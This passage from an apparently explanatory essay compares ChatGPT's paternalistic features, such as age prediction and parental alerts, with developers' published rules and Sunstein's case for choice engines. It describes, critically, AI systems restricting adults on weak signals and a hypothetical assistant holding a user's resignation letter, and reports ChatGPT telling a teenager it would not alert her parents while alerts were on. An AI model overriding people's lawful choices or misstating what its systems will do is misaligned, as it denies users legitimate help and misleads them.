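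| What it does | restricts content | messages a chosen adult | messages a parent | offers help or calls the authorities |
| Consent | no | yes, and she can withdraw it | teenager agrees to link accounts and can unlink them | no, and no opt-out |
| Notice to the user | after the move | before any message | none described | none described |
| Human review | none described | yes | yes | yes |
| Appeal | selfie or ID | none described | none described | none that Wang and colleagues judged adequate |
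| Published error rates | no | no | no | no |

Companies most need to publish error rates for systems that act without the user's consent. A user deciding whether to turn on Trusted Contact could refuse because OpenAI hasn't told her how accurate it is. Users can't refuse age prediction on those grounds, although some can avoid it by verifying their age first.

Publishing a count of interventions wouldn't be enough to judge their accuracy. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) examines the total that OpenAI released in October. The referrals concern threats to other people, so they aren't paternalism, but they illustrate the problem. OpenAI didn't say how many conversations they came from, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The 200 could include nearly every real threat or a small fraction of them, and most could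 be correct or mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo found no commitment to include error rates for age prediction.

### What developers' rules say about paternalism

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people's choices. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* summarizes the aim as maximizing helpfulness and user freedom while minimizing harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, describes a balance between users' autonomy and precautions against harm or abuse. Neither summary settles what ChatGPT should do when a lawful choice might hurt only the person making it.

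Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives more definite guidance. Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should generally err on the side of her autonomy. In one example, a user wants to fix a software bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may say so, but should then fix it her way. With the resignation letter, the same approach would mean mentioning the 80% and then sending the letter.

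Under the constitution, Claude should also adjust its behaviour if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but it shouldn't make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. A model that uses the time of day and the age of an account to estimate a user's age relies on this kind of information, but combining many weak signals may still produce a well-founded estimate.

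Rules like these apply to what a model writes, and a company's other systems may work differently. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT's replies took into account that a user was 13, while OpenAI's age prediction still treated the account as an adult's. In another test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old on a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents, though parental alerts were on. So users can't predict what a company's classifiers and reviewers will do from a promise that its model will respect their autonomy.

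### Sunstein's choice engines and their critics

Sunstein's defence of paternalistic AI is about helping people choose and gives little support to stopping them. People often harm their future selves in ways they ignore at the time, and economists call these harms internalities. For example, someone buying a car may look at the price and forget about years of fuel bills. A choice engine that knew how far the buyer drove could recommend a car that would cost less overall. Because it can adapt to each buyer, it avoids a common objection to paternalistic laws, that they treat everyone alike.

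Sunstein also sees dangers. Companies could use the same engines to exploit people's biases, and the AI might have biases of its own.

Nudging is the approach Sunstein developed with the economist Richard Thaler. Its critics, including the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, argue that planners rarely know what people really want well enough to correct their choices. Personalized AI could solve this problem only to the extent that it can work out what a particular person wants, and the evidence from digital twins isn't encouraging.

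Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, worried in 2017 that nudges based on personal data can be far more powerful than ordinary ones, because a system can keep adjusting them to a person who doesn't notice. She thinks privacy notices and consent forms offer little protection. Melissa McCradden and Roxanne Kirsch, writing about medicine in 2023, warned of "algorithmic paternalism", in which doctors trust a model over what patients know about themselves. Age prediction carries a similar risk when the prediction outweighs an adult's true birth date.

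By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, a nudge must be easy to avoid without much burden. The teen version of ChatGPT meets that standard for an adult who doesn't mind taking a selfie to verify her age. It is much less clear that the teen version meets it for someone who won't give a stranger a scan of her face. An adult who couldn't verify her age at all would face a restriction rather than a nudge.

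### How close this is to the resignation case

These ChatGPT features try to identify things that are already true of a user, such as her age or distress, and they mostly respond by restricting content or notifying someone else. None of them predicts whether a user will regret a decision or stops an adult from doing anything as important as leaving her job.

Age prediction is the closest in procedure. The system acts automatically and without the user's consent, its statistical estimate can outweigh what she has said about herself, and she can contest the decision only afterwards. An assistant that handled resignations this way would hold the user's letter and email her an invitation to prove the forecast wrong. She has no equivalent of a passport to prove how her next year will go, so an appeal process that works reasonably well for age would be nearly useless to her.

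ChatGPT for Teens can also suggest Study mode, which offers hints instead of answers, when a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment. In the institute's tests with Study mode off, ChatGPT gave this reminder in 91% of 80 runs and completed the assignment in all 80. The institute considers that too weak for schoolchildren, but giving a reminder and then complying is about what the assistant should have done for an adult who wanted to resign.
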